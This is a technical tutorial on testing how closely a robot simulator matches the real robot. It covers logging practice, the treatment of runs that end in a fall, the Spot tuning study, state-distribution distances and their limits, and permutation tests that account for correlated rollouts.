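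Zhang, Sha and colleagues recorded a robot's commands during 80 successful block-pushing runs. When they replayed those commands in the simulator, 17 of the runs failed. They suggest that slight mismatches in friction and starting position may have caused the failures.

Badithela and colleagues allowed for placement errors by running 20 simulated trials for each real start position, with starts drawn from a 2 cm square around it. They also used the same random seed in both environments, because one of their policies chooses actions partly at random. Both groups wanted to compare success rates, but their methods also suit comparing visited states, for which the tester would pool the states from the 20 trials. The square should be about as wide as the real placement error, because a wider one would spread out the simulated states too much.

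### Timing, start-up and repeats

Each log should have one row per policy decision. The simulator should include any delay between the policy's command and the motor's response, because that delay changes how the robot moves. A delay in the time stamps doesn't affect the motion, so the tester should correct it in the log. If a joint is turning at 10 radians per second, an offset of 5 milliseconds between two signals shifts the recorded angle by 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, relative to the other signal.

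Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real robots often have hidden filters and safety limits that the simulator lacks. Where the robot allows it, recording both the policy's action and the command the motor received shows when a filter or limit has changed the action.

The tester also has to decide whether to include the start of each run. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026), which had a robot walk in circles, analysed each run from the start of the command to its end. This is suitable if the question is how the robot performs over a whole run, including start-up. If the question is about the settled gait, the tester should cut the same amount of time from the start of both the simulated and real logs. Start-up matters more in short rollouts, since one second is a quarter of a four-second rollout but 5% of a 20-second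 one.

Repeating each command on the real robot provides a *noise floor*, the distance between two sets of real rollouts of the same policy. Five runs of one command give ten pairs to compare. No simulator can be expected to match the real rollouts more closely than they match each other, and a statistical test can use the noise floor to judge whether a measured difference between simulation and reality is more than variation between runs.

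The repeated runs should cover the same conditions the result is meant to cover. A motor's maximum torque falls as the battery voltage drops, and temperature and wear also change how a robot moves. Five consecutive runs on a fresh battery would therefore give a noise floor that is too low for a robot that works all day. Alternating the commands is also better than finishing all the runs of one before starting the next, because otherwise the last command would always run on the emptiest battery.

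Simulated runs also need repeating. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that some simulators that run many copies of a scene on a graphics processor produce different results from identical starting states, both between copies and between runs.

### Runs that end in a fall

Discarding failed runs can hide most of the difference between simulation and reality. Suppose a tester plans 100 runs of 1,000 steps in each environment. The robot falls in 2 of the simulated runs and 20 of the real ones. Each fall occurs after 500 steps, and the robot stumbles for the last 50 of them. Otherwise, it walks identically in both environments. The table gives the share of steps spent walking, stumbling and down.

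| What the tester does with failed runs | Simulator | Real robot | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the robot as down until step 1,000 | 98.9%, 0.1%, 1.0% | 89.0%, 1.0%, 10.0% | 0.099 |
| Stops the log at the fall | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0% | 98.9%, 1.1%, 0% | 0.010 |
| Drops the whole run | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 |

If the robot earns a point for every step it isn't down, its average total is 990 in the simulator and 900 in reality. A total variation of 0.099 allows for a loss of up to 99 points, which covers the actual loss of 90. Stopping the logs at the fall would give a false limit of 10 points, and dropping the failed runs would give a false limit of zero.

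It is easy to make the mistake of ending the recording when the robot falls, because simulators often reset the robot immediately and a human operator may cut the power. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) represents the time after an episode ends with rows in which an added signal changes from 0 to 1 and all the other signals are zero. A tester can fill the rest of the planned run with such rows.

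Kostrikov and colleagues developed this for imitation learning, where ignoring the time after an episode ends can distort what a program learns. In one of their examples, going back and forth before reaching the goal could earn more reward than going straight there.

With a Wasserstein distance, the size of the added signal relative to the others affects how heavily a fall counts, so testers should also report the number of falls in each environment. Some runs end early without a failure. Miller and colleagues, for example, treated a simulated robot that ran off the edge of the terrain much like one that had run out of time. In a comparison, testers can avoid such endings by planning runs that fit inside the test area.

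Failures can also remove a whole command from the data. Dao and Fern tried their method on Digit, a humanoid robot that consistently fell when told to walk backwards. The hardware data therefore contained no valid backward walking, and tuning the simulator did not reproduce the falls. Policies retrained in that simulator failed in the same way as the original. Dao and Fern warn that the measured distance can then be low even though the gap remains, because the data don't cover the states where the mismatch occurs.

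They also argue that adding the falls to the data would not solve the problem, because a robot can fall in many ways and an automatic search might match the data by making the simulated robot fail for an unrelated reason. This is a strong objection to using falls to repair a simulator, but a weaker one to counting them when judging it. If every fall is recorded as the same end state, the comparison ignores how the robot landed, and a higher rate of falls in reality than in simulation is a mismatch whatever the cause.

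### The Spot study

Miller and colleagues used this kind of comparison to improve the simulator in which they trained Spot. Under their first policy, the real robot had produced less torque than expected, swung its legs slowly, and overshot its joint targets. They suspected joint friction and motor torque limits, which they couldn't easily measure without taking the robot apart.

The researchers recorded joint positions, joint velocities and actions on Spot under four command sequences. The first told Spot to run forward at 4 m/s, and the second told it to move in each of six directions at 1.5 m/s. The third changed the commands at random, and the fourth came from a human user. Spot performed each sequence five times, for 20 hardware runs in total. They then gave the same commands to multiple simulated robots.

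They scaled the signals with constants from Spot's control law, which converts an action a into a motor torque:

torque = 60 × (0.2a + q₀ − q) − 1.5v

Here q is the joint's position, q₀ its default position and v its velocity. Multiplying position by 60, velocity by 1.5 and the action by 0.2 × 60 = 12 expresses all three in newton-metres. A position difference of 0.1 radians then counts as much as a velocity difference of 4 radians per second, because each changes the torque by 6 newton-metres. These constants are the same in simulation and on the robot, so the scaling also stays fixed when the simulator is changed.

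Before tuning the simulator, they measured how long a command took to reach the robot and return a confirmation, and accordingly delayed each simulated action by 5 milliseconds. They compared the simulated and real data for each command sequence using the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and combined the results in a weighted average. To reduce this average, they used CMA-ES, a search method that tries a batch of settings and moves the next batch towards the best ones. The search adjusted eight parameters, two for friction and six for the motor's limits in each direction, and tried 1,000 versions of the simulator in 100 rounds of ten.

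| Parameters | Starting value | Tuned value |
|---|---|---|
| Hip friction | 0 N·m | 0.008 N·m |
| Knee friction | 0 N·m | 0.180 N·m |
| Torque limits | ±70 N·m | 97.00 and −108.79 N·m |
| Speed limits | ±20 rad/s | 25.03 and −22.22 rad/s |
| Speeds at which the torque limit starts to fall | 0 rad/s | 9.48 and −8.32 rad/s |

The higher friction in the knees is plausible because they contain a screw mechanism that the hips lack. Miller and colleagues retrained the policy in the tuned simulator, and Spot then ran at over 5.2 m/s on an outdoor track, at times with all four feet off the ground. The earlier policy had reached 3.7 or 3.8 m/s (the paper gives both figures), and Spot's standard controller reaches 1.6 m/s.

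Miller and colleagues also had both policies accelerate from a standstill to 4 m/s in simulation and on the robot. With the new policy, the knee actions and torques and the body's forward speed agreed more closely between simulation and the robot. The forward speed is especially useful evidence because the search had not used it. Some mismatch remained as the legs swung back, which they attribute to power supply limits that the simulator left out.

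The increase in speed shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how much of the improvement came from matching the distributions. The researchers also slightly changed the reward weights before retraining. The search raised the torque limits well above their starting values, and the researchers did not test a policy trained with only that change.

They also did not test the match on commands held out from tuning the simulator. The run to 4 m/s resembled one of the sequences used for tuning, so it is weak evidence about the match when turning or walking sideways. They did not compare a range of policies to see whether a smaller distance predicts better transfer.

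The paper gives no values for either distance, before or after tuning. It also gives no noise floor, although five repeats of each sequence would have been enough to estimate one. The simulated data contained no sensor noise, so even perfect physics would have left some distance from the real data. Without the distances and a noise floor, a reader can't tell whether the tuned simulator differed from the robot by more than the robot's own runs differed from one another.

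## Computing the distance between two sets of visited states

After scaling the logs, the tester has two lists of rows, one from the simulator and one from the robot. In Dao and Fern's experiments with the Go2, each list had 12,800 rows of 36 numbers, with a position, a velocity and an action for each of the twelve joints. Several measures can reduce the two lists to a single distance, and they vary in how much data they need and which differences they can't detect. All of them can weight every row equally or, to estimate the discounted distribution, weight the row at step t by γᵗ.

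### Total variation and KL divergence on binned states

Computing total variation requires a probability for each state, but a continuous signal such as speed almost never takes exactly the same value twice. The usual solution is to divide the signal's range into bins, with the same edges for both logs, and treat the share of each log's rows in a bin as that bin's probability.

Total variation does not depend on how far apart the bins are, so it can be the same for small and large differences in speed. Suppose the bins are 1 m/s wide and the simulated robot's speeds are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m/s. If the real robot is slightly fast throughout, with speeds of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s, the logs differ only at 1 and 6, and the total variation is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the real speeds are instead 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 m/s, the logs differ only at 5 and 10, and the total variation is again 0.2, even though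 the real robot had a burst at twice the highest simulated speed.

The result also depends on bin width. If every real speed is 0.1 m/s higher than the simulated one, bins 0.1 m/s wide give a total variation of 1, and bins 1 m/s wide can give 0. Narrow bins are also more affected by chance variation. For two sets of n independent samples from the same distribution, spread evenly over K bins, the measured total variation averages about √(K/(πn)). With 1,000 samples in each set, this average is 0.08 for 20 bins and 0.18 for 100 bins.

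Binning becomes impossible with many signals. Ten bins per signal make 100 cells for two signals and 10³⁶ cells for 36 signals, so nearly every row would have a cell to itself and even two real runs would seem to have nothing in common. Computing total variation directly from the samples, without bins, doesn't help, because the estimate need not approach the true value, however much data there is (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009, *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*).

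Bins are still useful for one or two signals that people understand, such as body height and forward speed. Im, Kwak and Branson (2020), in *Evaluation metrics for behaviour modeling*, judged simulated fruit flies partly by histograms of quantities such as speed and distance to the nearest fly. They recommend plotting the histograms as well as computing a distance between them, because the plot shows which way the simulation is biased.

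The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* uses the same bins but compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) ln( p(s) / q(s) )

For the robot whose state was upright, stumbling or fallen, KL(real ‖ sim) is 0.040 and KL(sim ‖ real) is 0.035. Because the KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, a tester should always report the order.

The ratio makes KL(real ‖ sim) sensitive to states that the robot visits and the simulator almost never does. Suppose the real robot spends 5% of its time on the ground. If the simulated robot spends 0.1% of its time there, the divergence is 0.15, and if it spends 0.0001%, the divergence is 0.49. Total variation only rises from 0.049 to 0.050.

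If the simulated share is zero, the divergence is infinite. This happens in both speed examples, since no simulated speed equals 6 or 10. Testers can avoid an infinite result by adding a small number to every bin's count, but the divergence then depends on the number they add. With ten bins, adding 1 to each count gives a divergence of 0.05 in both speed examples, while adding 0.01 gives 0.90.

### Wasserstein distance

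The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the states are. For two lists of n rows, it pairs each simulated row x with a real row y so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible:

W = min over pairings η of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y_η(i)‖

For a single signal, the tester finds the best pairing by sorting both lists and matching them in order. If the simulated speeds are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m/s and the real speeds are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s, all five differences are 1, so the distance is 1 m/s. If the real speeds are instead 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 m/s, the differences are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, which also average 1 m/s. If the lists have different lengths, the tester can compute the area between their cumulative distribution curves, which gives the same answer as sorting when the lengths are equal.

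The Wasserstein distance therefore also fails to distinguish extreme values from others. Both comparisons raise one simulated value by 5 m/s, either from 1 to 6 or from 5 to 10, so the distance is the same. Squaring the sorted differences, averaging them and taking the square root distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 and 2.24. In a log of 12,800 rows, a single row that is 5 m/s too high adds only 0.0004 m/s to the unsquared distance. Comparing the maximum and the highest percentiles directly is a better test for extremes.

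With several signals, each simulated row must be paired with the same real row for every signal, so sorting no longer works. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show how to compute the distance with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Two lists of 12,800 rows give 164 million distances between simulated and real rows. The running time of common exact solvers grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows, so 12,800 rows would take about 2,000 times as long as 1,000 rows.

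Getting enough data is a harder problem. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that with n samples of d signals, where d is more than two, the error in the estimated distance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with three signals and 4,096 times as much with twelve. A robot with a regular gait may need less, because its joints move together and reach only a small part of the possible states. Even so, a few minutes of hardware data are unlikely to be enough to estimate the full distance over 36 signals accurately.

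Dao and Fern avoid both problems by computing the distance for each joint separately and averaging over the joints. They do this for positions, velocities and actions, and add the three averages. This takes 36 pairs of sorts, which are quick enough to repeat for every version of the simulator during tuning.

Averaging the distances for each signal does not measure how the signals move together. Suppose 1 means a leg is forward and 0 means it is back. In the simulator, both legs are back half the time and forward half the time, giving the points (0,0) and (1,1). The real robot alternates its legs, giving (0,1) and (1,0). Each leg on its own is forward half the time in both environments, so the averaged distance is zero, even though the simulated robot hops and the real one walks. The Wasserstein distance computed on both legs together is 1, because every simulated point must move by 1 to reach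 a real one.

Dao and Fern argue that this hardly matters in their work, because the robot's shape, controller and foot contacts largely determine how its joints move together. The changes they make to the simulator mostly affect the joints individually. This is a good reason to use the average when tuning friction or motor models. The argument is weaker when a tester doesn't yet know what is wrong with the simulator, since a fault in foot contact could well change the timing between legs. Adding a column for the difference between two joints covers the most likely cases with little extra work. In the example, the difference between the legs is always 0 in simulation and either −1 or 1 in reality, so the distance for that column is 1.

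Averaging can also hide a fault in one joint. If one of twelve joints has a distance of 0.6 and the others have a distance of 0, the average is 0.05. Testers should report each joint's distance along with the average.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses whole rows but doesn't need to pair them. It relies on a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two rows are. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

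k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² )

The width σ sets how quickly it falls. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems*, use the standard estimate:

MMD² = average k(sim, sim) + average k(real, real) − 2 × average k(sim, real)

If the two distributions are the same, a simulated row is on average as similar to a real row as to another simulated one, so the terms in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) cancel. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

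For the hopping and walking robots, with σ = 1, two different points from the same robot have a similarity of 0.368, and any two points from different robots have a similarity of 0.607. The average similarity within each robot's set of points, including each point's similarity of 1 to itself, is 0.684. MMD² is therefore 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.155. Because this is nonzero, MMD detects the difference in coordination that the averaged Wasserstein distance missed.

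However, with σ = 1 m/s, MMD² is 0.08 in both speed examples, so it doesn't separate them. If the extreme speed were 100 m/s instead of 10, the Wasserstein distance would rise from 1 to 19, but MMD² would still be 0.08, because a similarity of nearly zero can't fall much further. A very wide kernel is also a problem, because it compares little more than the averages. A common compromise is to set σ to the median distance between rows. The tester should compute this median from the real data alone, as with the scales of the signals.

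MMD has a simple formula but takes more computation than sorting. Comparing two lists of 12,800 rows requires calculating about 490 million similarities, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that MMD's error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2) regardless of the number of signals, so four times the data halves the error.

That rate can be falsely reassuring when there are many signals, because the MMD itself may shrink. Suppose the tester adds ten signals that have the same distribution in both environments, are independent of everything else, and each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This divides MMD² by 243, which can make a previously obvious difference hard to distinguish from noise. Widening the kernel or leaving out unimportant signals reduces the effect.

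Solowjow and colleagues point out that the estimate is above zero even when the two distributions are identical. One cause is that the average includes each row's similarity to itself. With 1,000 independent rows in each list, this adds at most 0.002 to MMD².

Solowjow and colleagues used MMD to compare the long-run distributions of moving systems, including people. They applied their test to raw motion-sensor readings to identify which recordings came from someone walking with a knee brace, and it did better than standard alternatives. This task is similar to detecting a stiff joint in a robot's gait.

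MMD may add little when tuning simulators. Miller and colleagues combined it with the Wasserstein distance, but Dao and Fern report that they didn't need MMD.

### The classifier test

The classifier test trains a classifier to tell simulated rows from real ones, instead of using a fixed formula. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The tester labels the simulated rows 0 and the real rows 1, shuffles them together, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The tester then trains the classifier on the training set, measures its accuracy on the test set, and checks whether that accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

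Neighbouring rows in a robot log are almost identical, so the tester should put each rollout entirely in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier could score well by matching test rows to training rows from the same rollout.

With equal numbers of simulated and real rows, accuracy has a simple connection to total variation:

best possible accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

For the robot that was upright, stumbling or fallen, the total variation was 0.109, so a classifier can be at most about 55% accurate. It reaches that accuracy by guessing "simulated" when the robot is upright and "real" otherwise. In both speed examples, the best possible accuracy is 60%.

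A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the total variation. An accuracy of 75% means that the total variation is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the distributions match, or that the classifier is too simple or was trained on too little data.

A classifier's accuracy can be misleading when the two lists differ in length. With ten simulated rows for every real one, a classifier that labels every row "simulated" is right 91% of the time. To correct for this, the tester can use equal numbers of rows, or average the accuracy on simulated rows with the accuracy on real rows. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests also moving the cutoff at which the classifier switches from one label to the other, because training for overall accuracy favours the larger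 group.

The method's main advantage is that it learns which combinations of signals matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether a small neural network could distinguish research papers from different fields by their text. The network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of fields, while a standard MMD test did so in 88% to 100% of trials.

The test's main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the test can't use the full sample to measure accuracy, which makes it unsuitable for small data sets. Accuracy also discards information, since a correct label counts the same whether the classifier's confidence was 51% or 99%.

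### What a classifier found in simulated flies

A study of fruit flies shows that a classifier can detect much that single-signal distances miss. In *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting*, Eyjolfsdottir and Branson (2026) trained a neural network on videos of groups of flies. They gave it a stretch of real movement and let it simulate what followed, frame by frame. They wanted to know whether the simulated and real movement had the same distribution, which is also the question for a robot simulator.

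They first compared 58 features one at a time, dividing each Wasserstein distance by the histogram's range. By this measure, the simulation was close to reality. Their main model had an average distance of 0.005 for positions and poses and 0.056 for velocities, which they had rescaled to spread out the small values.

They then trained a classifier on single frames. Using the velocities of 29 features, it reached an accuracy of 92% on just the first four simulated frames. If the frames were balanced between real and simulated, the total variation distance between real and simulated velocities was at least 0.84. As a control, they trained a classifier to separate two halves of the real data, and its accuracy stayed near 50%.

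Poor coordination explains part of the difference. The model drew each value for the forward, sideways and turning speeds and the wing movements separately from a set of possible values. A classifier given only one of these features was right 52% to 53% of the time, but one given all of them reached 67%. A classifier given just the two wings reached 63%, which suggests the simulated flies did not coordinate their wings properly. However, the features the model predicted as continuous values, such as leg movements, accounted for much more of the 92%.

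The results also depended on which signals the classifier saw. Over the first 64 frames, its accuracy was as low as 65% for the main model when it saw only positions and poses. One variant of the model did well on this test although its flies hardly moved. Eyjolfsdottir and Branson explain that a fly that stands still keeps its starting pose, which is a real one. A simulated robot that froze could mislead a test that used only joint positions in the same way.

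A classifier can rely on details that have no effect on the task, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the behaviour is badly wrong. The simulated flies walked with a realistic gait and spent 7% of their time extending a wing in courtship, compared with 6% for real flies. In the Spot study, a classifier could have identified the real rows by their sensor noise alone, which the simulated data lacked. Adding realistic noise to the simulated signals removes this clue. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend checking which rows the classifier labels most confidently and which features it relies on.

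The real-against-real control reveals faults in the test itself, but its value depends on how the tester divides the data. If both halves contain frames from the same recordings, the control leaves out differences between recordings. In their earlier study, Im and colleagues trained the control classifier to separate flies of the same genetic line in different videos, and its accuracy was still close to 50%. For a robot, the equivalent control would compare runs from different days. Im and colleagues also gave the classifier two seconds of movement instead of a single frame, so it could use the order of events. Biologists who watched the same kind of clips correctly told real flies from simulated ones about 67.5% of the time, slightly less often than the classifier.

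### Learning a density ratio

A single distance doesn't show where the two logs differ. A density ratio does, because it gives a value for every state:

w(s) = d_real(s) / d_sim(s)

For the three-state robot, the ratio w is 0.87 when upright and 1.75 when stumbling or fallen. A perfect match would give w = 1 everywhere. The total variation is half the average of |w − 1| over the simulated rows.

One way to estimate the ratio is to use the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the odds, multiplied by a known constant, equal the density ratio. If f(s) is the probability that a row is real, then

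w(s) = f(s) / (1 − f(s)) × (number of simulated rows / number of real rows)

If f is 0.8 and the lists are equally long, the state is four times as likely in reality as in simulation. If there are ten simulated rows for every real one, the same f means it is forty times as likely. The formula needs accurate probabilities, but neural networks are often overconfident, so the tester should check on held-out data that about 80% of rows with f near 0.8 are real.

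The tester can also learn the ratio directly. Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, use a method that searches for the positive function g with the highest value of

(average of ln g over real rows) − (average of g over simulated rows) + 1

This works because each state contributes d_real ln g − d_sim g, which is highest when d_real/g = d_sim, or g = d_real/d_sim. Putting this g back into the formula gives KL(real ‖ sim), so the method also estimates the KL divergence without bins. If the search covers only a limited set of functions, the result with unlimited data can't exceed the true divergence.

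With finite data, the search needs such limits because g could otherwise become enormous at each real row and almost zero at each simulated row, which would raise the score without bound. Katdare and colleagues therefore restrict the class of functions and penalize complicated ones. They use the ratios to predict how a policy will perform on the real system, which is a separate problem from measuring the mismatch.

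The ratio is especially useful for rare events. For the robot that fell twice as often in reality as in simulation, the ratio for a fall is 2, however rare falls are. But rare events provide few rows for estimating the ratio. If the simulation log has 3 falls and the real log has 6, the estimated ratio is 2, but chance could easily produce that difference. If the simulator never visits a state that the robot does, the true ratio is infinite, and any finite estimate depends on the penalty and on neighbouring states.

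### Which distance limits the loss in performance

Total variation gives the limit derived earlier, TV/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and 1. KL divergence gives a similar limit through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). For the three-state robot, a KL(real ‖ sim) of 0.040 limits the total variation to 0.142, compared with the true value of 0.109. Pinsker's inequality becomes useless once the KL divergence reaches 2, because total variation can't exceed 1.

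The classifier test can't put an upper limit on the loss, because that requires a maximum for the total variation and the classifier's accuracy gives only a minimum. Even an accuracy of 52% therefore doesn't guarantee that the loss is small.

The Wasserstein distance gives a limit when the reward changes smoothly with the state and action. Let L be the most that the reward can change per unit of distance, which mathematicians call its *Lipschitz constant*. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the limit

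|J_sim − J_real| ≤ L × W(μ_sim, μ_real) / (1 − γ)

This follows from the pairing of rows, since two paired rows a distance D apart have rewards that differ by at most L × D. W is the average of D over all pairs, so the average rewards differ by at most L × W and the returns by at most L × W/(1 − γ).

Suppose the reward is 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, and γ is 0.99. With simulated speeds of 1 to 5 m/s and real speeds of 2 to 6 m/s, the average rewards are 0.3 and 0.4, so the returns are 30 and 40. The Wasserstein limit is 0.1 × 1/0.01 = 10, which equals the true difference, while the total variation limit is 20. If every real speed is instead 0.1 m/s higher than the simulated one, the Wasserstein limit falls to 1, but the total variation limit, with narrow bins, rises to 100.

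The Wasserstein bound fails when the reward has a jump. Suppose a robot earns a point per step while its body is above 30 cm. If the simulated body stays at 31 cm and the real body at 29 cm, the Wasserstein distance is 2 cm, but the real robot earns no points. Penalties for falls and collisions often have such jumps. The tester can measure those events separately with total variation and use the Wasserstein distance for the smooth part of the reward.

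The limit requires the full Wasserstein distance, in the same scaled units as L. The averaged one-dimensional distance isn't enough in general, because it is zero between the hopping and walking robots even though a reward for alternating the legs would give them very different returns. But the one-dimensional distances are enough if the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one signal, such as a separate penalty for each joint's speed. The tester can then multiply each signal's distance by that term's Lipschitz constant, add the results and divide by 1 − γ.

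MMD gives a limit of the same form, with a measure of the reward's complexity under the chosen kernel in place of L. Few testers could calculate this measure for a real reward function, and with a Gaussian kernel it is infinite for any reward with a jump. With a Gaussian kernel, the total variation is also at least MMD/√2. A large MMD therefore proves a mismatch, but a small one doesn't by itself put a limit on the loss.

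Some papers use the Wasserstein distance to measure one-step errors in the dynamics instead of differences in visitation. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trains humanoid robots in several simulators at once, gives an upper bound of γL_V ε/(1 − γ) on the difference in return. Here ε is the largest Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, and L_V is the most that the expected future return can change per unit of distance between states. *IDEA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound for teams of small vehicles.

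This requires the expected future return to vary smoothly with the state, which is a much stronger assumption than a smooth reward. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) calls this condition indispensable, because a small error in the next state can greatly change the future return if that return has a jump. Fan and Ramadge argue that the condition usually fails for robots, since a slight push on a leg can be enough to make a robot fall. If a shift of 1 cm reduces the return by 50 points, the Lipschitz constant L_V is at least 5,000 per metre. With γ = 0.99 and a one-step error of 1 mm, the limit is then at least 495 points, on a scale where the highest return is 100. The limit based on visitation avoids this problem because it only requires a smooth reward.

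### Matching the measure to the data

No single measure meets every need, so it makes sense to combine an easily computed distance for each signal with at least one measure that compares whole rows.

| Situation | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One to three signals | Total variation on bins, or the full Wasserstein distance | Total variation depends on bin width |
| Many signals and plenty of data | Classifier test | May react to sensor noise or other harmless details |
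| Little real data | Averaged one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, with MMD as a check | The average misses coordination, and MMD depends on kernel width |
| Interest in extremes | Density ratios, highest percentiles and counts of falls | Few rows to estimate them from |

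## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Even two batches of runs from the same robot differ, so a tester has to work out how much of the distance between simulated and real runs could come from chance.

### Why equal distributions give a positive distance

Suppose a robot stumbles 10% of the time and its simulator is perfect. In 100 independent readings from each, one log might contain 8 stumbles and the other 12, which gives a total variation distance of 0.04. Swapping the counts would give the same distance, because a distance can't be negative. Chance errors therefore don't cancel over many repeats the way they do in an ordinary average. The measured distance averages about 0.034, although the true distance is zero. Taking four times as many readings would halve that average.

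The noise floor shows how large this effect is on the real robot, but comparing it with the distance to the simulator is fair only if both are computed from equal amounts of data. If the tester computes the noise floor from pairs of single real runs, the distance to the simulator should also come from single runs. Pooling 20 real runs and 1,000 simulated ones reduces the part of the distance that is due to chance, so the distance to a faulty simulator could fall below a noise floor based on single runs.

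### Successive states carry little new information

A robot barely moves in a fiftieth of a second, so each row of a log largely repeats the one before. Sixty-four four-second rollouts at 50 Hz contain 12,800 rows. If the correlation ρ between one row and the next is 0.98, the *effective sample size* is

N_eff = N × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 12,800 × 0.02/1.98 ≈ 129

The average of the signal is then only as precise as the average of 129 independent readings. *Lunar regolith effects on low-frequency antennas for Dark Ages 21-cm measurements* (2026) gives this formula for a first-order autoregressive series, in which the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step. Here the correlation would be 0.98 after one step, 0.96 after two steps and 0.36 after one second. The result is sensitive to ρ, since 0.99 would give 64 independent readings and 0.97 would give 195.

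The formula treats the 12,800 rows as one long series, but correlations don't carry over from one rollout to the next. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) gives a version for short series:

N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σₖ ((N − k)/N) ρₖ)

Here ρₖ is the correlation between rows k steps apart. With the same pattern of correlations, each 200-step rollout is equivalent to 2.7 independent samples, and all 64 rollouts together are equivalent to 171. This assumes the rollouts begin at random points in the settled gait.

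Legs swing back and forth, so a joint angle is negatively correlated with its value half a stride earlier, and the first-order formula no longer fits. The tester then needs the correlations at many lags. *Graphical Comparison of MCMC Performance* (2010) explains that adding up the estimates at every lag doesn't work, because the noise in the sum doesn't disappear as the series gets longer. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* (2026), which deals with simulated stars, uses a common solution and stops the sum at the first lag longer than five times the *autocorrelation time* (the number of rows per independent sample), as estimated up to that lag. It also treats the estimate as unreliable if the series is shorter than 50 autocorrelation times. For ρ = 0.98, the autocorrelation time is 99 steps, so the tester would need a run of 4,950 steps, or about 99 seconds.

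Ignoring the correlation can make chance variation look like strong evidence of a real difference. With 20 equally likely bins and 12,800 independent rows from each environment, chance alone would give a total variation of about 0.02. With 129 effective samples, it could give as much as 0.22. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and advises finding the level at which an experiment truly starts afresh. For a robot, that is usually the rollout, but it may be the day if conditions change from day to day.

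### Shuffling whole rollouts

A *permutation test* avoids having to estimate the correlation. If the simulator is perfect, the labels "simulated" and "real" are arbitrary, so exchanging them between rollouts should make no systematic difference. The steps are:

1. Compute the distance between the simulated and real rollouts.
2. Put all the rollouts in one pool and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, keeping each rollout whole.
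3. Compute the distance between the new groups in exactly the same way. This includes retraining any classifier and recalculating any scale that came from the real runs.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
5. Find the share of all these distances, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. This share is the *p-value*.

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a significant difference.

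Suppose four simulated runs of 1,000 steps spend 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% of their time stumbling, and four real runs of the same length spend 4%, 6%, 7% and 8%. The averages are 2.75% and 6.25%, so the total variation distance is 0.035. There are 70 ways to divide the eight runs into two labelled groups of four, and four of them give a distance of at least 0.035. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Treating all 8,000 steps as independent would have given a p-value below one in a trillion.

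The number of rollouts limits how small the p-value of a permutation test can be. Three simulated and three real runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and swapping the two groups leaves the distance unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1. With five of each, the minimum is 0.008. Adding only simulated runs also lowers the minimum, which is about 0.0006 (1/1,771) for three real runs and 20 simulated ones. However, three real runs still provide little information about how much the real robot's behavior varies.

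If the runs follow several commands, the tester should shuffle the "simulated" and "real" labels only among runs of the same command. Miller and colleagues repeated four sequences five times each on Spot. With five simulated runs of each sequence as well, there would have been about four billion ways to assign the labels.

Testing 36 signals separately at a 5% threshold would fail a perfect simulator on 1.8 of them on average. A simple remedy is to record the largest of the 36 distances in each shuffle and compare the largest original distance with those maxima. This only makes sense if the signals are on a common scale.

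The test assumes that whole rollouts have the same distribution in simulation and in reality, which is a stronger condition than visiting the same states equally often. If the real runs differ from one another much more than the simulated runs do, the test may reject equality even when the pooled states match.

### A robot among live guppies

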